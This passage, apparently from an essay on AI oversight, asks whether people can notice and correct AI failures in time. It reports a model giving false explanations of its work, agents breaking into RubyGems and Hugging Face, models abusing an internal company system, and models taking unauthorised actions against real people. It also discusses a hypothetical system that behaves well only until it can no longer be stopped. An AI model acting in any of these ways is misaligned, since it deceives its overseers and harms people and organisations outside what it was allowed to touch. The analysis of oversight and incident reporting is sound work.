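The repair fixed only part of the problem. Less evidence supports the more frightening part of Karnofsky's story, in which repeated punishment teaches AI systems to plan far ahead and wait until nobody can stop them. Fable 5.2's false explanations helped it with its immediate task, and one person found them within days. Karnofsky also worries about a system that behaves well only while people are in charge, as King Lear's daughters did before he gave up his throne. Nobody can test this safely, because the test would require handing over control.

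### People who could intervene but don't

Noticing a fault does not help if the person who notices it has a reason to do nothing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a government official who can override an AI system's decisions. If things go badly after an override, the official gets the blame, whereas people blame the machine if the official lets its decision stand.

Suppose an official thinks an AI system's decision has a 60% chance of being wrong. Overriding it is the better choice, but doing so carries a 40% chance of personal blame, while leaving it alone carries almost none. An ambitious official may therefore allow a decision that both the official and the public would rather stop, even though the off switch works and the AI does not resist.

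Bostrom and Yudkowsky offered this as a point about incentives, without data on how often it happens. Institutions can change the incentives by protecting people who intervene in good faith and punishing those who ignore warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would give managers a reason to act. Liability would not help much if a company depended on its agents so heavily that stopping them would cost more than paying the damages.

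Something similar can happen inside an AI company, where stopping a model may delay its release. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI patched the internal system that its models had been abusing and kept training them. The known facts do not show whether commercial pressure, overconfidence or an honest mistake led to that decision.

### Two weeks to test a new model

Outside testers get little time. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. The assessment covered the model's ability to do AI research, so it could not have shown much about how the model behaves when cheating would help it succeed.

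METR published that summary on 1 September and its summary for the next version, Mythos 5.2, 69 days later, on 9 November. METR (2026) considered the new model a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It had made its observations on an early version of the model by 23 September, just over three weeks after publishing its conclusions on the previous one.

Competition may explain this pace, but METR gives no reason for the 10-day limit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition often makes companies careless, citing meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation, where firms could leave workers or customers to bear the harm from accidents. They argue that such races end once regulation makes the companies pay for accidents.

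They also think safety can help a company win. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample. It also helped that everyone could see when a car hit someone and whose car it was.

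### What aviation did differently

Aviation is the most hopeful precedent, because it became very safe largely by learning from accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX shows both how correction works and how it can come too late. In October 2018, one crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators recovered the flight data and within weeks suspected software that had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Boeing and the American regulator told pilots how to respond, and Boeing started work on a permanent fix. In March 2019, before the fix was ready, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the United States did not let it fly passengers again until late 2020.

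Much of this applies to AI. Every 737 MAX had the same software, just as every copy of a model has the same faults, so investigators could learn about the whole fleet from one accident. AI companies keep transcripts, which resemble the data from flight recorders. Authorities could ground all the aircraft at once, and a company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Even so, the second aircraft crashed after people had noticed the fault and put a temporary fix in place.

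The comparison fails because a crash is obvious, while a stolen password or a fabricated result may look like ordinary work until someone checks. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction between transport, where people can usually trace a road accident to a faulty product, and social media, where people still disagree after years of research about which social harms are due to the algorithms that choose what users see. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A warehouse agent that crashes a forklift is like the transport case, while one that slowly drives good suppliers out of business is closer to social media.

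An AI system might behave better when it is being inspected, which an aircraft cannot do. Engineers also understand how an aeroplane stays up, whereas nobody can fully explain how a language model chooses its actions. Transport safety has had more than a century to develop, and in the early decades of the car, people did not expect manufacturers to be responsible for safety. Most importantly, the transport industry could survive its worst accidents and learn from them, which would not be possible after a permanent loss of control over AI systems.

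AI companies also investigate many of their own accidents. The European Union's AI Act requires them to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty has important limitations. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in might go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty with its purpose in mind.

Software security may be a closer precedent than aviation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, recalls that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet. Attackers had the advantage for a while. Defenders then improved browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster, paid people to report them, and used automated tools to find them before attackers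 did. Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach resilience. In a guide published by their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe it as reacting nimbly to unforeseeable effects instead of trying to prevent all harm.

That history is reassuring about damage people can recover from, but it is weaker evidence about agents that might interfere with the recovery. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was not painless. They also find governments' record on resilience underwhelming. In May 2026 they were still waiting for the US federal government to take concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing.

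### Finding and fixing mistakes in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels to help people notice danger early. At level 0 there are no signs of loss of control, and at level 1 signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The break-ins of 2026 are hard to place on this scale because they began in supposedly controlled tests but affected real organisations.

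Companies found several of these incidents late and partly by luck. OpenAI learned that its models were abusing an internal system only when the system crashed. Its agents attacked the software repository RubyGems in May, but this became public only in September, after the Hugging Face break-in drew attention to such behaviour.

Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on an AI agent and missed a set of test runs with internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts that METR had requested, and they included a break-in from January. Without that request, the break-in might have stayed hidden for longer, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access to company records.

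Some repairs were simple once people knew about the problem. The same partner had built all the tests where Anthropic's four break-ins occurred, so Anthropic knew where to look for the faulty setup. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its security tests. Fixes like this work whatever goals a model has. Repairing the model itself is harder, as Fable 5.2's false explanations show, and knowing whether the repair has worked is harder still.

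The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so in the system card for Mythos 5.1, then its most capable model.

If new versions keep arriving about every 10 weeks, a fault that takes seven months to find could persist through three of them before anyone starts to fix it. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic found the break-in, British testers had seen Mythos 5, a later and more capable model, take unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.
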